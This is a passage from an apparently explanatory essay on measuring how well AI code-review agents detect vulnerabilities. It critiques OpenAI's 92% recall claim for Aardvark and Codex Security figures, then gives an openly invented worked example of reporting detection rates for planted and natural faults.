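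The way researchers confirm faults can further affect which faults are selected. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* notes that a stricter standard for deciding who has the disease can raise a test's measured sensitivity, especially if the standard and the test respond to the same features. A rule that admits only vulnerabilities with a working proof-of-concept input could likewise raise the measured sensitivity of a fuzzer, which finds faults by producing such inputs. The rule is still useful for planted faults. For natural faults, the company should also keep those that developers confirmed by reasoning, and report their detection rate separately.

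Choosing merged changes at random and having several experts examine each one far more closely than usual could avoid much of this selection, but it would take an enormous amount of expert time. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that around 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. At that rate, the experts would have to examine about 4,200 commits to collect 50 faults. They would also miss some faults, and many of the 50 they collected wouldn't be vulnerabilities.

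### OpenAI's 92% for Aardvark

In October 2025, OpenAI announced Aardvark, a security agent that used GPT-5 to search repositories for vulnerabilities, tried to trigger those it found, and proposed repairs. In tests on what OpenAI called "golden" repositories, it identified "92% of known and synthetically-introduced vulnerabilities". OpenAI wrote that this demonstrated high recall and real-world effectiveness.

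The figure combines natural and planted faults without giving the proportion of each, so the rate on natural faults could be much lower than 92%. If natural faults make up a share *h* of the total, Aardvark's rate on them is lowest when all its misses are natural ones, which gives

lowest possible rate on natural faults = 1 − 0.08 / *h*

| Natural faults as a share of the total | Lowest possible rate on natural faults |
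|---|---|
| 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 20% |

The rate on natural faults could also be higher than 92%, if Aardvark missed mainly planted ones. To interpret the claim, a reader would need to know:

- how many vulnerabilities there were, since 23 out of 25 would have an interval of 75% to 98%, and 460 out of 500 an interval of 89% to 94%;
- how many were natural and how many planted, with a rate for each;
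- what kinds they were, and whether a memory fault or a missing permission check was more typical;
- who or what planted the synthetic ones, and how OpenAI confirmed that they worked;
- when the natural ones became public, and whether GPT-5 could recall them;
- whether the developers had used the same repositories while improving Aardvark;
- whether Aardvark searched whole repositories or single commits, and how many times;
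- what counted as identifying a vulnerability;
- how many false alarms it raised on the same code.

OpenAI's announcement has none of this. It offers some evidence from real use, including ten vulnerabilities in open-source projects that received CVE identifiers, but these discoveries don't give a detection rate.

The figures for its successor, Codex Security, have the same limitation. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* reports 792 critical and over 10,561 high-severity vulnerabilities in 30 days of testing. It also reports a false-positive rate less than half that of the early prototype, but the prototype's rate was not published, so the actual rate is unknown. Yang and colleagues later measured 47.5% for GPT-5.6 sol in the Codex Security plugin. The model, the faults and probably the scoring were different, so this result doesn't refute the 92%,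 but a buyer who relied on the 92% would have greatly overestimated the plugin's performance on those faults.

### Reporting a result

The invoice company can do better than this with its 200 planted faults and 40 natural ones from its own records. For the natural ones, it would find the pull request that introduced each fault and have the reviewer read it with all later history removed. Here is an invented set of results, with the mix taken from the 40 natural faults:

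| Kind of fault | Planted faults detected | Share of natural faults |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 33 of 60 (55%) | 45% |
| Resource exhaustion | 24 of 40 (60%) | 20% |
| Exposed secrets | 28 of 30 (93%) | 5% |
| Injection | 27 of 30 (90%) | 10% |
| Files and data | 16 of 20 (80%) | 5% |
| Trust in the browser | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15% |
| All | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100% |

Reweighting lowers the planted rate from 70% to 63%, mostly because exposed secrets and injection are easy for this reviewer to detect and rare in the company's code. Suppose the reviewer detects 20 of the 40 natural faults, or 50%. The mix of these six kinds can't explain the remaining gap of 13 percentage points. Natural faults might be harder to detect than planted ones of the same kind, with *k* at about 0.8, but chance could also explain the gap because the interval for *k*, roughly 0.6 to 1.1, includes 1.

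The company shouldn't multiply future planted rates by 0.8 and treat the results as measurements. A new version of the reviewer might get better at catching planted faults but not natural ones, which would change *k*. Running the new version on the 40 natural faults as well takes little work and avoids having to assume that *k* stays the same.

Faults that someone writes to escape a particular reviewer are a separate population, and neither the planted rate nor the natural rate applies to them.

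For accidental faults, the company could report its result like this:

> Version 2 of the reviewer, with its everyday prompt and tools, examined each pull request once. We counted a detection when its report correctly explained the fault. The reviewer detected 140 of 200 planted faults (70%, 95% interval 63% to 76%). Experts and a language model wrote these faults, and we confirmed each one with a working attack or a developer's judgement. Weighted by the mix of faults in our records, the rate is 63% (56% to 71%, treating the mix as exact). The reviewer also detected 20 of 40 natural faults from our records (50%, 35% to 65%). Testers, customers or developers had already found all 40, so the rate may be lower for faults that are still unknown. The reviewer raised false alarms on 30 of 200 paired controls (15%, 11% to 21%) and on 6 of 100 ordinary changes (6%, 3% to 12%). We estimate that it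 detects about half of the accidental vulnerabilities of these six kinds in our pull requests. We planted no race conditions and no faults spread over several pull requests, and we make no estimate for either. The results apply to this version, this prompt and our own code.
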